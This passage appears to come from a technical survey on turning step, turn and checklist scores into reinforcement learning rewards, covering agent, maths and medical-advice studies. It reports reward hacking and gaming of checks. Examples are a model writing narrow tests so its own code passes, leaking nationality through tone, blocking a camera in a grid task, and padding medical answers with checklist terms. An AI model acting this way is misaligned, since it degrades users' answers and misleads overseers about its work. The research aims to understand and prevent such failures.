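The turn scores kept rising during the 50 training updates, but the outcome score fell after update 30. The agent often kept gathering evidence until it ran out of budget, without committing to a result. By the end of training, it was making 166 tool calls per task, compared with 52 for an agent trained on outcomes alone.

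| Training | Content Selection | Fine Cut | All tasks | Turns per run | Runs cut off by a budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.657 | 0.152 | 0.284 | 41.7 | 1.5% |
| Outcome only | 0.821 | 0.201 | 0.413 | 45.1 | 0.3% |
| Turn scores at constant weight | 0.482 | 0.239 | 0.334 | 82.4 | 44.1% |
| Turn scores, weight reduced to zero | 0.804 | 0.293 | 0.447 | 56.9 | 6.2% |

These scores come from 81 tasks based on six films that the agent had not seen in training. With turn scores at constant weight, the agent scored 0.482 on Content Selection, which is lower than before training and about what it would have got by selecting every shot.

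The scoring rules may explain this. Another look at the footage can earn +1 whenever it reveals something relevant, while writing the answer to a file may count as routine. The judge penalizes repetition only if the agent runs the same command and gets the same output three turns in a row. None of the rules depends on how many turns are left. Each score may therefore be fair by these rules, even though they don't account for the consequences of not finishing.

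### Reducing the weight of the turn scores

Zhao and colleagues' remedy was to use the turn scores only early in training. They kept $\lambda$ at 0.5 until update 20, reduced it to zero by update 30, and trained on outcomes alone for the last 20 updates. For update $u$ between 20 and 30, the weight was

$$\lambda=0.5\left(1-\frac{u-20}{10}\right)^3,$$

which has already fallen to about 0.06 at update 25. The agent kept some of the habits that the turn scores had encouraged. It looked at 130 images per task, compared with 84 for the agent trained on outcomes alone, but it finished far more often than with a constant weight.

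Adding turn scores to outcome scores brought only a small gain, from 0.413 to 0.447. Fine Cut accounts for about 0.03 of this gain. On the other three types, the average was 0.568 with the turn scores and 0.559 without them, although Content Selection and Rough Cut got slightly worse. Zhao and colleagues report a single training run for each version, so differences this small may be due to chance.

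The improvement on Fine Cut is larger, plausibly because turn scores can distinguish good turns from bad ones, even though they don't show when to stop. An outcome score gives every turn of a run the same credit, which is a bigger problem when a long run mixes many good and bad turns. Before training, the turn judge rated 17% of the agent's turns on Fine Cut as positive and 36% as negative, compared with 43% to 55% positive and 9% to 12% negative on the other types.

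The remedy also depends on a judgment of the whole output. Zhao and colleagues chose updates 20 to 30 after seeing how the outcome scores changed with a constant weight. Someone with only the turn scores would have seen steady improvement and had no reason to reduce their weight.

### Buying compared with browsing

Step scores can also discourage an agent from finishing because of what developers compare them with. In *Decision Models Are General-Purpose Process Reward Models*, Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) scored an agent's steps by asking a model that answers yes/no questions with a probability whether each step had made progress towards completing the task. One of their two benchmarks was WebShop, a simulated store where an agent must find a product, select the requested options and buy it.

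Before training, the agent mostly bought the wrong things, so its purchases reasonably got a low average score of 0.08. Its searches averaged 0.46, and all its steps together averaged 0.20. But training compared each step's score with the overall average, so searches got positive credit and purchases got negative credit. The agent learned to browse more and buy less, although it can't complete a task without buying something.

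Fan and colleagues fixed this by comparing each step only with steps of the same kind. A purchase then gets positive credit if it is better than the other purchases for the same task. Because the credits for each kind of step sum to zero, they no longer favor browsing over buying, and the outcome reward determines how often the agent does each. With this change, adding step scores to outcome rewards raised success on WebShop from 59.1% to 72.2%.

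On ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, the steps that complete a task already scored above average, so the simpler comparison worked. Success in rooms seen during training rose from 66.3% to 90.0%. The step scores helped especially early in training. In the first round, all eight attempts failed on 9 of 16 ALFWorld tasks and 14 of 16 WebShop tasks, so those outcomes didn't distinguish the attempts that came closer to success.

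Fan and colleagues kept the weight of the step scores constant and still got large gains. Their judge had advantages over the one in the video-editing study because it read the whole run and knew whether the run had succeeded. Its scores were therefore full-context labels. The runs were also shorter, with at most 50 steps on ALFWorld and 15 on WebShop. The two studies differ in too many ways to show which of these differences mattered most.

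The content of the judgment also mattered. In one test, Fan and colleagues replaced the judge with a rule that gave a score of 1 to any valid step that had an effect and didn't repeat an earlier one. The agent learned to look around and check what it was carrying, which satisfied the rule but didn't help complete the task. After 60 rounds, it succeeded in 11.4% of the episodes in familiar rooms, compared with 37.1% without any step scores and 72.1% with the judge's scores.

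Another way to discourage endless searching is to reward each achievement only once. Before training, *TRCA* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has a language model list useful conditions for a type of task, such as finding a relevant fact or completing a subgoal. One of its two step rewards is the increase in the weighted share of conditions that the agent has met so far. The total of these increases depends only on which conditions the agent has met by the end, however often it meets them. The other reward still counts a condition each time the agent meets it, so repetition can be rewarded.

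Some developers avoid asking a judge about each step. One reason, according to *TRACE* (2026), is that the scores of a trained process reward model may drift from the correctness of the final answer. *ProCredit* (2026) runs the task's acceptance checks after intermediate steps and credits each turn with the change in progress. Adding the same progress measure only to the score for the whole run did not improve performance, so the benefit came from crediting the right turn. This supports local labels, at least where a program can check partial progress. For the workshop room, such checks might register a hold or a payment but give no credit to the search that made them possible.

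### A judge who remembers earlier actions

The judges above can read a log of earlier actions. Older reward models for agents usually scored each moment separately and added up the scores, even when they learned from people who had watched the whole run. Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, proposed modeling the person as carrying a *hidden state*, a memory that each new event updates and that changes how the person values what follows. If $s_t$ is what the reward model can observe at time $t$, $a_t$ is the agent's action and $h_t$ is the hidden state, the person's score for the whole run is

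$$G=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}R(s_t,a_t,h_{t+1}),\qquad h_{t+1}=\delta(h_t,s_t,a_t).$$

The function $\delta$ describes how the memory changes. The score is still a sum, but the same action can now have different values at different times. The hidden state might record which part of a gymnastics routine the athlete has reached, or the mood of someone rating a household robot. It might also represent a bias, such as giving extra weight to the best or most recent moments.

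In one task, an agent moves around a square that contains a key and a treasure zone. It gets a reward of 1 for each time step in the treasure zone, but only if it has already visited the key. The reward model takes the agent's position and action as input, which don't show whether the agent has visited the key.

Suppose the agent spends either 10 or 40 steps in the treasure zone:

| | 10 steps in the treasure zone | 40 steps in the treasure zone |
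|---|---|---|
| With the key | 10 | 40 |
| Without the key | 0 | 0 |

A plain sum can't reproduce these scores, because the extra 30 steps are worth 30 in one row and nothing in the other. Adding a reward for being where the key is can partly compensate, but an agent trained on that sum might stay there, as the editing agent kept gathering evidence.

Early and colleagues trained several models on the total scores of runs, without any scores for single steps. On the key task, a plain sum of step scores predicted the totals with an average squared error of 7.76, compared with 0.39 for the hidden-state model that did best across their tasks. The hidden-state model also recovered the rewards for single steps more accurately, and its memory distinguished moments with and without the key.

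The agent needs this memory too. Agents given the model's hidden state along with its rewards performed almost as well as agents given the true ones, and sometimes better. Agents given the true rewards but only the visible state did poorly. On the key task, such an agent can't tell from its position whether to head for the key or the treasure.

However, a program produced all the scores that Early and colleagues used. Their results show that a model can recover a hidden state when there is one, but they don't show that people judge this way. *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (2024) provides some evidence about people. Its participants judged whether an agent behaved respectfully, and they often relied on sequences of actions, for example whether the agent had picked up garbage before it collected an apple.

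Later work kept the dependence on history but changed the model or the feedback. *Preference Transformer* (2023) fits a weighted sum of history-dependent rewards to people's choices between runs, so some moments can count more than others. *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback* (2025) studies how an agent can learn from a single category label for each complete run. But *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) noted that most methods still assumed a sum of independent rewards. A language model that reads the log of a run doesn't need a separate hidden state to keep track of earlier events, but it may still ignore important ones, such as how much of the budget remains.

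### Approval of each step, judged with foresight

In the video-editing study, the outcome score was more trustworthy than the turn scores. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) consider the opposite case, in which an agent can use its early actions to make a bad final result score well. They call this *multi-step reward hacking*. At least two of the steps are necessary for the undeserved score.

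In the main experiment, the model Gemini 1.5 Flash solves a programming problem in two steps. First it writes ten tests, each with an input and the expected output. Another model rewards it for tests that are valid and correct, but doesn't check whether they cover the problem well. Gemini then writes the code, and its reward is the share of its own tests that the code passes, minus a small penalty for long code.

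Suppose the problem is to decide whether a number is prime. The model could write ten tests that all use prime numbers, and then a program that always answers "yes". Every test is correct and the program passes them all, but the program doesn't solve the problem. Someone who checks the tests one at a time would find nothing wrong, because the fault is that the set includes no numbers that aren't prime.

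Ordinary reinforcement learning credits the test-writing step with its own reward and with the later reward for the code. The model therefore learned to write simple tests that made the coding step easy. Its total reward was high, but its code did badly on held-out, high-quality tests.

MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". It credits each step only with the reward for that step, which should include an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later:

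$$\text{credit for step }t=r^I_t+r^A_t.$$

Here $r^I_t$ is the immediate reward and $r^A_t$ is the overseer's approval. In the programming experiment, Farquhar and colleagues used the same rewards for both methods. The reward for the tests served as approval, and the only change was that the reward for the code no longer affected how the model learned to write tests. The model trained with MONA got a lower total reward but wrote better code, as measured by the held-back tests. This held across ten training runs of each method.

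Here, local labels worked better than their sum, but MONA didn't make them more informative. The approval still didn't reflect how well the tests covered the problem, but the model gained nothing in training from exploiting that gap by writing narrower tests. The researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer so that there was room for improvement, which may have affected what it learned.

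MONA can't prevent cheating within a single step. In the same experiment, a model could write code that recognizes each test input and returns the expected answer. Farquhar and colleagues therefore recommend making each step no larger than the overseer can judge accurately.

### When the overseer cannot foresee the result

The turn credit in the video-editing study also rewarded each turn only for itself, but its judge assessed what the turn had added so far, whereas MONA needs an overseer who can predict what a step will lead to. An overseer of the editing agent would have to approve of looking at footage early on and disapprove of it once the agent needed to start rendering.

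Mistakes in these predictions matter more than they do when training adds up telescoping labels. Ordinary training, without discounting, credits each step with its own label and all later ones, so a wrong estimate just after the step cancels out. MONA uses only the step's own label, so the error remains. In the Lisbon example, the hasty judge gave the Tuesday flight +0.4 for no good reason. A model trained with MONA on that judge's labels would learn to prefer the flight, whatever hotel came next.

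MONA also keeps an agent from learning good plans that the overseer doesn't understand. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played Move 37, which looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues expect that an agent trained with MONA could hardly have learned this move, because an overseer would have disapproved of it. They accept this limitation because, outside games with clear rules, a high score for a baffling strategy may mean that the agent has exploited a flaw in the scoring system.

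Approval has to depend on whether a step looks like a good idea to the overseer, not on the score it eventually leads to. Farquhar and colleagues tested this in another experiment, in which a model first rewrites a loan application as a summary without the applicant's nationality and then decides on the loan from that summary. They constructed the data so that using nationality would improve the score. Ordinary training taught the model to hint at nationality through the tone of its summary, and MONA avoided this. But the hints returned when the researchers based approval of a summary on the decision that a fixed copy of the model then made from it.

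More skilled predictors can cause the same problem. If the overseer asked a prediction market how well a summary would score, traders might notice the hidden hint and correctly predict a high score. The overseer would then reward the hint without understanding it.

But the overseer's predictions don't have to be perfect. In a third experiment, an agent on a grid has to push one block into a hole, but it can get more reward by blocking a camera and pushing in two. Farquhar and colleagues added random errors to the approval. With larger errors, the agent had to consider more future steps to do the task well. It blocked the camera when it looked too far ahead, but even with large errors, some intermediate range of steps produced the intended behavior.

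*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced the exact approval in this environment with approval from trained classifiers. An agent trained with exact approval did the task as intended in 99.9% of runs and never cheated, while an agent given ordinary training cheated in 91.5%. With the best learned approval, the agent also never cheated, but it did the task as intended in only 11.9% of runs. Heath trained this agent for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original study, so it may have had too little training to learn either behavior.

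## Training on summed scores: solution steps in mathematics and checklists in medicine

In the studies of agents, the task, the judge and the rule for crediting steps all varied at once, so it is hard to tell which made an agent keep searching. Two experiments keep the labels the same and change only the rule for combining them. One uses scores for the steps of mathematical solutions, and the other uses a checklist for medical advice. In both, models trained on a sum learned to collect points without giving users what they had asked for. Other rules reduced this problem but did not eliminate it.

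### Planning without solving

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, trained a process reward model on the step labels that Lightman and colleagues had collected, then used its scores to train small models on competition problems. The reward model gives a step a positive score if it looks correct and a negative one if it looks wrong. Under the usual rule of adding up a step's own score and all later ones, the credit for step $t$ is

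$$G_t=r_t+r_{t+1}+\dots+r_n.$$

The paper works through a nine-step attempt in which the model plans in the first three steps and carries out the plan in the other six. The table shows each step's score and its credit under three rules. These credits leave out the comparison with other attempts at the same problem, which training also uses.

| Step | Activity | Score | Sum | Minimum | Softened minimum |
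|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planning | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.70 | −0.14 |
| 2 | Planning | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.70 | −0.19 |
| 3 | Planning | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.70 | −0.23 |
| 4 | Solving | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.70 | −0.27 |
| 5 | Solving | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.70 | −0.32 |
| 6 | Solving | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.70 | −0.21 |
| 7 | Solving | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.70 | −0.25 |
| 8 | Solving | −0.22 | −0.54 | 0 | −0.08 |
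| 9 | Solving | −0.32 | −0.32 | 0 | −0.05 |

Under the sum, the planning steps get positive credit, so training makes them more likely. Every solving step gets negative credit, including steps 4 and 6, which the reward model had scored as correct. Planning steps averaged 0.90 and solving steps −0.03, presumably because a plan contains less that can be wrong. If the model had stopped after its plan, it would have scored 2.71, compared with 2.54 for the whole attempt.

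Models trained this way learned to plan a solution without carrying it out. When asked for the sum of three fractions involving sines and cosines, one model described seven steps, ending with adding up the results, but never calculated anything. The video-editing agent that kept gathering footage behaved similarly.

The task was to rotate one complex number around another, and the attempt's final answer, $6-5i$, appears to be right, although Cheng and colleagues describe the steps with negative scores as incorrect. If the answer is right, the reward model scored at least the last step wrongly, and no rule for combining the scores could have corrected that.

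### Crediting steps with the worst score

Developers who use a process reward model to choose among finished solutions often rank them by their lowest step score. Cheng and colleagues therefore used the minimum in training too, in a method they call PURE. If step $w$ has the lowest score, the credit for step $t$ is

$$G_t=\begin{cases}\min(r_t,\dots,r_n) & \text{if } t\le w,\\ 0 & \text{if } t>w.\end{cases}$$

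Steps before the worst one get the same score as it does because they led up to it, while later steps get nothing because they don't affect the minimum. In the example, the lowest score is −0.70 at step 7, so training makes the first seven steps less likely, much as an outcome reward would after a wrong answer. An extra planning step can no longer raise the score.

To apply this rule without rewriting their training code, they multiplied each score by a weight that is larger for lower scores and then added up the results as usual:

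$$r_i^*=\frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\;r_i.$$

The sum approaches the lowest score as $T$ approaches 0, because all the weight shifts to that score, and it approaches the mean as $T$ grows and the weights even out. The last column of the table uses $T=1$, which puts the largest penalty on step 5, the first step with a negative score. The training runs used $T=0.1$.

Using a mean would not have solved the problem in this example, because it would only divide every credit in the sum column by nine. The planning steps would still have positive credit and the solving steps negative credit.

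With the sum, training collapsed after 25 updates, even when a tenth of the roughly 8,000 problems also had an outcome reward. By update 80, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average score on five mathematics tests had fallen to about 30, from 39.5 before training. With the minimum, training stayed stable for over 200 updates. The table shows the results for this model, with averages for the other four tests calculated from the published scores.

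| Reward during training | All five tests | AMC23 test | Other four tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.5 | 47.5 | 37.5 |
| Outcome reward on every problem | 48.3 | 60.0 | 45.3 |
| Step scores, minimum | 49.3 | 60.0 | 45.4 |
| Step scores, minimum, and outcome reward on 10% of problems | 53.3 | 82.5 | 46.0 |

Training on the minimum of the step scores worked about as well as training on outcome rewards, and on one of the tests it reached the same accuracy with only about 30% of the updates. So the step labels contained useful information that was lost when the scores were summed.

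The combination of both rewards did best, but nearly all of its lead in the table comes from one test. It also came first for two other models, by 2 to 3 points, so the advantage is probably real but smaller than it appears in the table.

### What the minimum does not prevent

When training used step scores alone, taking the minimum only delayed the failure. At update 270, the share of correct answers fell sharply while the reward kept rising. The model had begun to reply "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing at all. The reward model scores each step using only the text up to that point, so its score for "Thank you." couldn't reflect that no solution followed. Every run without outcome rewards eventually failed this way. The table doesn't show these failures because it reports results from each run's best saved version.

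The minimum may even encourage such replies, because it rewards a model for leaving out risky steps. In the nine-step example, stopping after the plan would give a minimum of 0.75, compared with −0.70 for the whole attempt. A sum instead rewards a model for adding safe steps. Labeling the last step for whether the solution is complete, as Hard2Verify does, would give "Thank you." a low minimum.

Another version of the training compared attempts in a way that penalized those with more steps. The software started a new step at every blank line, so the model stopped writing blank lines and its whole solution counted as one step. One such solution treated a triangle as right-angled when it wasn't and got the wrong length. Cheng and colleagues fixed the loss of separate steps by changing the comparison.

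Outcome rewards on 10% of the problems prevented the empty replies, but they checked only the final answer. In a run that gave the step scores double weight, the model began to write long, repetitive solutions that the answer checker accepted, and training collapsed within five updates. Treating these solutions as wrong didn't help much, because the model learned to repeat itself in different words, which the repetition detector missed.

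### Easy points on a medical checklist

A model trained on medical checklists answered the message "My baby has a fever" with about 10,900 characters of advice. The answer failed both criteria physicians had written for this case, one of which was that the advice to seek care should not be buried in a long text.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* explains such answers by *compensation*, in which points for easy criteria make up for a missed important one. For example, a checklist for a question about a baby's fever might have five criteria worth one point each. Three cover urgency (asking how old the baby is, listing the warning signs that make a fever an emergency, and saying where to go), and two cover home care (mentioning fluids and light clothing). An answer that covers only urgency scores three points, while one that covers everything except the warning signs scores four.

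| Answer | Weighted sum | Each group must hold |
|---|---|---|
| Urgency only | 3/5 | 3/5 |
| Everything except the warning signs | 4/5 | 2/5 |

Under the sum, the second answer wins, although the parent still doesn't know when to go to the hospital. If the points for a group count only when all of its criteria hold, the first answer wins. With groups $I_1,\dots,I_K$, group weights $w_k$, and $q_i=1$ if the answer meets criterion $i$ and 0 otherwise, the grouped score is

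$$R=\frac{\sum_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k w_k},\qquad s_k=\prod_{i\in I_k}q_i.$$

Grouping also changes how much each habit adds to the average score. Suppose a model asks the baby's age in 90% of its answers, says where to go in 90%, and lists the warning signs in 20%, independently of one another. Under the sum, going from never to always doing any one of these adds 0.20. Under the grouped score, going from never to always asking the age adds only $0.6\times0.2\times0.9\approx0.11$, because most answers still omit the warning signs and fail the group. The same change for the warning signs adds $0.6\times0.9\times0.9\approx0.49$.

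A language model can easily write a reminder about fluids, but recognizing an emergency takes medical reasoning that it may not reliably have. When both add the same number of points, a model trained with reinforcement learning will tend to learn to include the reminder first.

The researchers looked for this incentive before training any models. They edited a model's answers to 300 medical questions and measured how each edit changed three rewards, each on a 100-point scale. The first was the weighted sum. The second used the same criteria word for word, but put them in groups that each had to be met as a whole. The third was their own method, ProRubric, in which a model rewrites the checklist as two to five descriptions of what a good answer achieves. Each description has a failure condition, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels its points.

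| Edit to the answer | Weighted sum | Same criteria, grouped | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a checklist item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Recommend an unneeded high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

When checklist scores are summed, a model can gain far more by adding a medical term than it loses by deleting its most important advice. Grouping the checklist items removes the reward for the term but barely penalizes the deletion, perhaps because most of these answers had already failed the relevant group.

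### Higher coverage, worse advice

The researchers then trained Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, on each reward. They measured the results with HealthBench, a collection of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. *Coverage* is the score on detailed criteria written for each conversation, similar to those rewarded in training. *Appropriateness* is the score on criteria that physicians agreed on and training did not use, such as whether an emergency referral is clear. Each figure for a trained model is an average over three training runs.

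| Training reward | Coverage | Appropriateness | Length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6 | 54.1 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 | 11,700 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 33.8 | 34.9 | 10,400 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 34.9 | 36.7 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 | 9,800 |

Training on the summed scores raised coverage by 5.5 points but lowered appropriateness by 28.1. Grouping the same criteria recovered about a third of the loss in appropriateness. Having the judge read the whole list and give a single score from 1 to 10 recovered nearly 40%, as did ProRubric. Coverage rose in all of these runs, so a developer who looked only at coverage would have missed the loss in appropriateness.

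The loss came at least partly from adding up separate verdicts. Isolated labels weren't the cause, because the judge read the complete answer and the complete list under every rule.

None of the new rules brought appropriateness back to the level of the untrained model. ProRubric still adds up its groups, so a model can make up for failing one group by satisfying others. It slowed the decline in appropriateness but did not stop it. In a repeat of the training, appropriateness under the summed score fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within 50 updates and ended at 23.8. Under ProRubric, it was still 50.3 after 50 updates but ended at 35.3.

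Apparently, not every criterion in a group has to hold. Appropriateness was 36.3 with partial credit for each group and 36.9 with all criteria merged into a single group. With a single group, however, all the answers got the same reward in about two-thirds of the sets compared during training, which left the model less to learn from, and coverage was lower at 33.5. In all the successful variants, no criterion earns points separately.

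Physicians wrote the criteria behind both measures, but the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged whether the answers met them. On answers that physicians had also judged, the model agreed with them almost as well as they agreed with each other (0.62 against 0.65, where 1 is perfect). It did worse on criteria about complex responses (0.45 against 0.57). With a judge from the same family as the one used in training, the measured loss was only 8.2 points, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the judge.

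Two judges also compared pairs of medical answers without seeing a checklist. After ties and inconsistent verdicts were excluded, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model to the one trained on the sum in 66% of cases, and GPT-5.6-luna did so in 94%. The judges disagreed about ProRubric, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferring the untrained model in 33% of cases and GPT-5.6-luna in 80%, so it is unclear whether ProRubric made the answers better or worse overall.

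### Other explanations for the loss

Length alone doesn't seem to explain the drop in appropriateness. The model trained on the sum wrote answers almost four times as long as before, but a stricter length limit during training cut them by 42% and still left appropriateness at 27.1. Tripling the weight of critical criteria and removing formatting and duplicate criteria didn't help either (25.3). A strong penalty for moving away from the original model restored appropriateness to 49.3, but mostly by preventing the model from learning.

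The loss also depends on the subject. The researchers checked whether each answer in four domains dealt with the main request first, suited the user, left out unhelpful material, and separated what is known from what is uncertain. Training on a sum lowered this measure by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in writing.

Easy points may explain part of the pattern. In medicine, naming an item without discussing it earned about a third as much as adding real substance. It earned 13% as much in dialogue and nothing detectable in science or writing. Science answers got worse anyway, probably because the model added correct but unrequested material. The writing checklists also rewarded extra material, so the improvement in writing remains unexplained, though the model may have worked the additions into its text instead of appending them.

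In science, the wording of the criteria also mattered. ProRubric recovered 7.5 of the 11.2 points, while regrouping the original criteria or scoring them jointly recovered at most 3.2. Changing the rule is therefore not always enough to recover the loss, even when the rule causes part of it.

Other developers have tried to limit compensation. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* sets the reward to zero for answers that get stuck in repetition loops, mix languages or miss essential criteria. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* builds a graph for each question of how its criteria depend on one another, so that an answer can't earn full credit for a detail whose prerequisite is missing. The graph could show that "says where to go" is of little use without "lists the warning signs", but a person or model has to identify these relations.

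### Criteria missing from the list

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar reversal but explained it differently. After they trained a model on medical and science checklists, strong judges with the checklist preferred the trained model, while strong judges without it preferred the original. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. The researchers attribute the reversal to checklists that don't mention such faults.

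The medical study also tested this idea by adding one criterion to every checklist, for whether the answer dealt with the question, stayed within its scope and suited the person asking, while keeping the weighted sum. Appropriateness rose from 26.0 to 34.2, almost as much as it had with grouping. Adding the same criterion to ProRubric raised appropriateness from 36.8 to 43.1.

So a sum can do better if one of its terms assesses the whole answer. The two explanations are also compatible, since the missing criterion and the rule each account for part of the loss. But the new criterion requires nearly the same thing as the physicians' criteria, so some improvement is unsurprising. The judge also applied it badly. DeepSeek-V4-Pro reviewed a sample of the untrained model's answers that had failed this criterion and rated about half of the judge's verdicts unjustified.

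Judges' mistakes can also make grouping less effective. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the verdicts of the judges used in training with those of three stronger models. In medicine, when GPT-4o mini was the training judge, all three stronger models rejected 39% of the criteria it newly marked as satisfied early in training, and 65% by the end. With a better judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. In a third of the wrongly credited cases, the criterion required several things and the judge accepted an answer that had only some of them. Grouping combines separate criteria into requirements of this kind.

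Teachers argued about this problem before language models existed. Sadler (2009), in *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading*, examined grading schemes in which a teacher rates a student's work on several criteria and adds up the weighted ratings. Experienced graders sometimes find a work brilliant even though it isn't outstanding on every criterion, or mediocre even though it does well on each. Some then adjust the ratings until the total matches the grade they had in mind.

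Sadler argues that preset criteria can't fully determine the right grade, because they are only a sample of the criteria that might matter. Published grading schemes for essays typically list 6 to 12 criteria, but an incomplete collection of the criteria in such schemes had more than 50. Teachers may not notice that a criterion is important until they read a particular essay. The evidence comes mainly from conversations with academics, so it doesn't show how often this happens or that an overall grade is better than one based on preset criteria.

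Sadler also proposes a demanding test for a set of criteria. It should be impossible to find or create a poor work that is strong on all of them, or an outstanding work that isn't strong on all of them. Reinforcement learning is a good way to look for poor works that meet the criteria, because it rewards a model only for doing well on them. The ten-thousand-character answer about the baby's fever is an example of what this search can produce.

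### One score from the whole list

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, compared two ways to turn a checklist into a reward. In *explicit aggregation*, a judge checks each criterion and a formula computes the weighted share that the answer meets:

$$r=\frac{\sum_j w_jc_j}{\sum_j w_j},$$

where $c_j$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $j$ and 0 otherwise. In *implicit aggregation*, the judge sees the answer and all the criteria, labeled by importance, and gives one rating from 1 to 10. This is the overall score that recovered nearly 40% of the loss in the medical study.

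One of their questions shows how explicit weights can go wrong. It asks how much sodium bicarbonate a patient with severe acidosis should get in the first four hours. The checklist has seven criteria. Two are essential (weight 1 each), three important (0.7 each) and one optional (0.3), and one covers a common pitfall (0.9). An answer that meets all of them except the essential one about the dose scores

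$$\frac{5.3-1}{5.3}\approx0.81,$$

although the dose is what the question asked for. A judge who gives one overall rating can treat that failure as decisive. But nobody can read off how much weight the judge gave it, whereas the explicit formula is open to inspection.

Gunjal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model and got the best results overall with implicit aggregation. They found that fixed weighted sums offer more control but "can be brittle".

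The checklist still helped the judge give an overall rating, even when nobody added up the results for each item. On 1,000 HealthBench cases, a model trained on overall ratings scored 35.9% when the judge saw a checklist, 31.7% when it saw a reference answer instead, and 23.9% when it saw neither.

However, HealthBench itself computes a weighted sum of criteria, and its score rose in the later medical study while appropriateness fell. The 12-point advantage might therefore partly reflect better coverage rather than better advice. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, which used the separate physicians' criteria, provides stronger evidence for implicit aggregation. In that study, the overall score beat the sum by 10.7 points for the 4-billion-parameter model and by 18.1 points for an 8-billion-parameter model, but it helped little in science.

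### Why ranking is more forgiving

These large effects seem to conflict with *From Structure to Validity*, which found that reweighting or nesting the same verdicts makes little difference. With two different judges, all four formulas it compared picked the better of two answers in 71.3% to 73.3% of cases.

But nobody had trained the writers of these answers on the scores. In an ordinary set of answers, those that cover the minor points often get the main one right too, so a sum can rank them reasonably well. Training on the sum can remove this correlation. The comparison also didn't include a rule that requires criteria to be met together.

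Even among finished answers, a criterion's weight doesn't always match its effect on the sum. If a judge gives 0.9 or 0.1 on whether an answer recognizes an emergency but only 0.6 or 0.4 on its tone, the emergency counts four times as much despite equal weights. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* rescaled the scores, using correct labels, to remove such differences. On one dataset, this lowered the share of answer sets in the right order from 75.3% to 70.3%, partly because it also magnified errors in the scores with the smallest range. The paper defines the right order by the number of criteria each answer meets, so it doesn't test whether counting criteria is a good way to rank answers.

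In the medical study, researchers also trained the 4-billion-parameter model to imitate a published collection of answers, each the best of six by its checklist score. Appropriateness rose to 66.3, from 54.1 for the untrained model, and coverage matched ProRubric's. The model did worse on a medical exam, and imitation differs from reinforcement learning in more than how it uses the scores. Still, using checklist scores to pick the best of six finished answers caused none of the damage that came from rewarding a model for a weighted sum over 300 updates.

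## Fine-Grained RLHF: labels for phrases and sentences, and one for the whole answer

In the medical study, a summed checklist did less harm once it included a criterion for the answer as a whole. Wu and colleagues had already trained models on a reward of this kind in 2023, using a method they called Fine-Grained RLHF. RLHF stands for *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, the usual name for training on people's judgments. The models, T5-large and GPT-2 large, date from 2019, have fewer than a billion parameters, and wrote answers of only about a hundred words. The method might work quite differently on a current model that writes long reports. But Wu and colleagues tested what each label contributes, which few later studies do as clearly.

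### Three labels for one answer

The model gets a question and some Wikipedia passages, and writes an answer based on them. Many of the questions are ambiguous. For example, "Who was the prime minister of Canada in 1920?" has two answers, because Arthur Meighen succeeded Robert Borden that year. Annotators read each answer and labeled three kinds of fault:

| Fault | Part that gets the label | Agreement between two annotators |
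|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant, repeated or incoherent text | Sub-sentence (text between commas or semicolons) | 83% |
| False or unverifiable statement | Sentence | 92% |
| Missing information | Whole answer | 85% |

Annotators could highlight any span for the first two faults, but they rarely chose exactly the same boundaries. So Wu and colleagues used larger units, and the annotators agreed on those reasonably well.

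The third label, for missing information, could apply only to the whole answer. "Robert Borden was prime minister until 1920" is true and relevant, so an answer that says only this has no faulty span, even though it leaves out Meighen. Whether Meighen is missing also depends on every other sentence in the answer, since any of them could have mentioned him.

Annotators could still locate missing information by marking the sentences in the passages that the answer should have used. They judged 75% of the answers incomplete. Of the sentences they marked, 31% contained part of the answer itself, 42% contained important background, and 27% contained minor background.

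### How the labels become one reward

Wu and colleagues trained a separate reward model for each type of fault. The relevance model gives each sub-sentence +1 if it detects no fault and −1 otherwise, and the factuality model does the same for each sentence. Both take the complete answer as input, so their labels are full-context. The completeness model gives the whole answer a single score.

During training, each score counts at the last token (a word or piece of a word) of the part it describes. For token $a_t$ of an answer $y$ to a question $x$, the reward is

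$$r_t=\sum_{k=1}^{3}\sum_{j}\mathbb{1}[t=T^k_j]\,w_k\,R_k(x,y,j)\;-\;\beta\log\frac{P_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)}{P_{\text{init}}(a_t\mid s_t)}.$$

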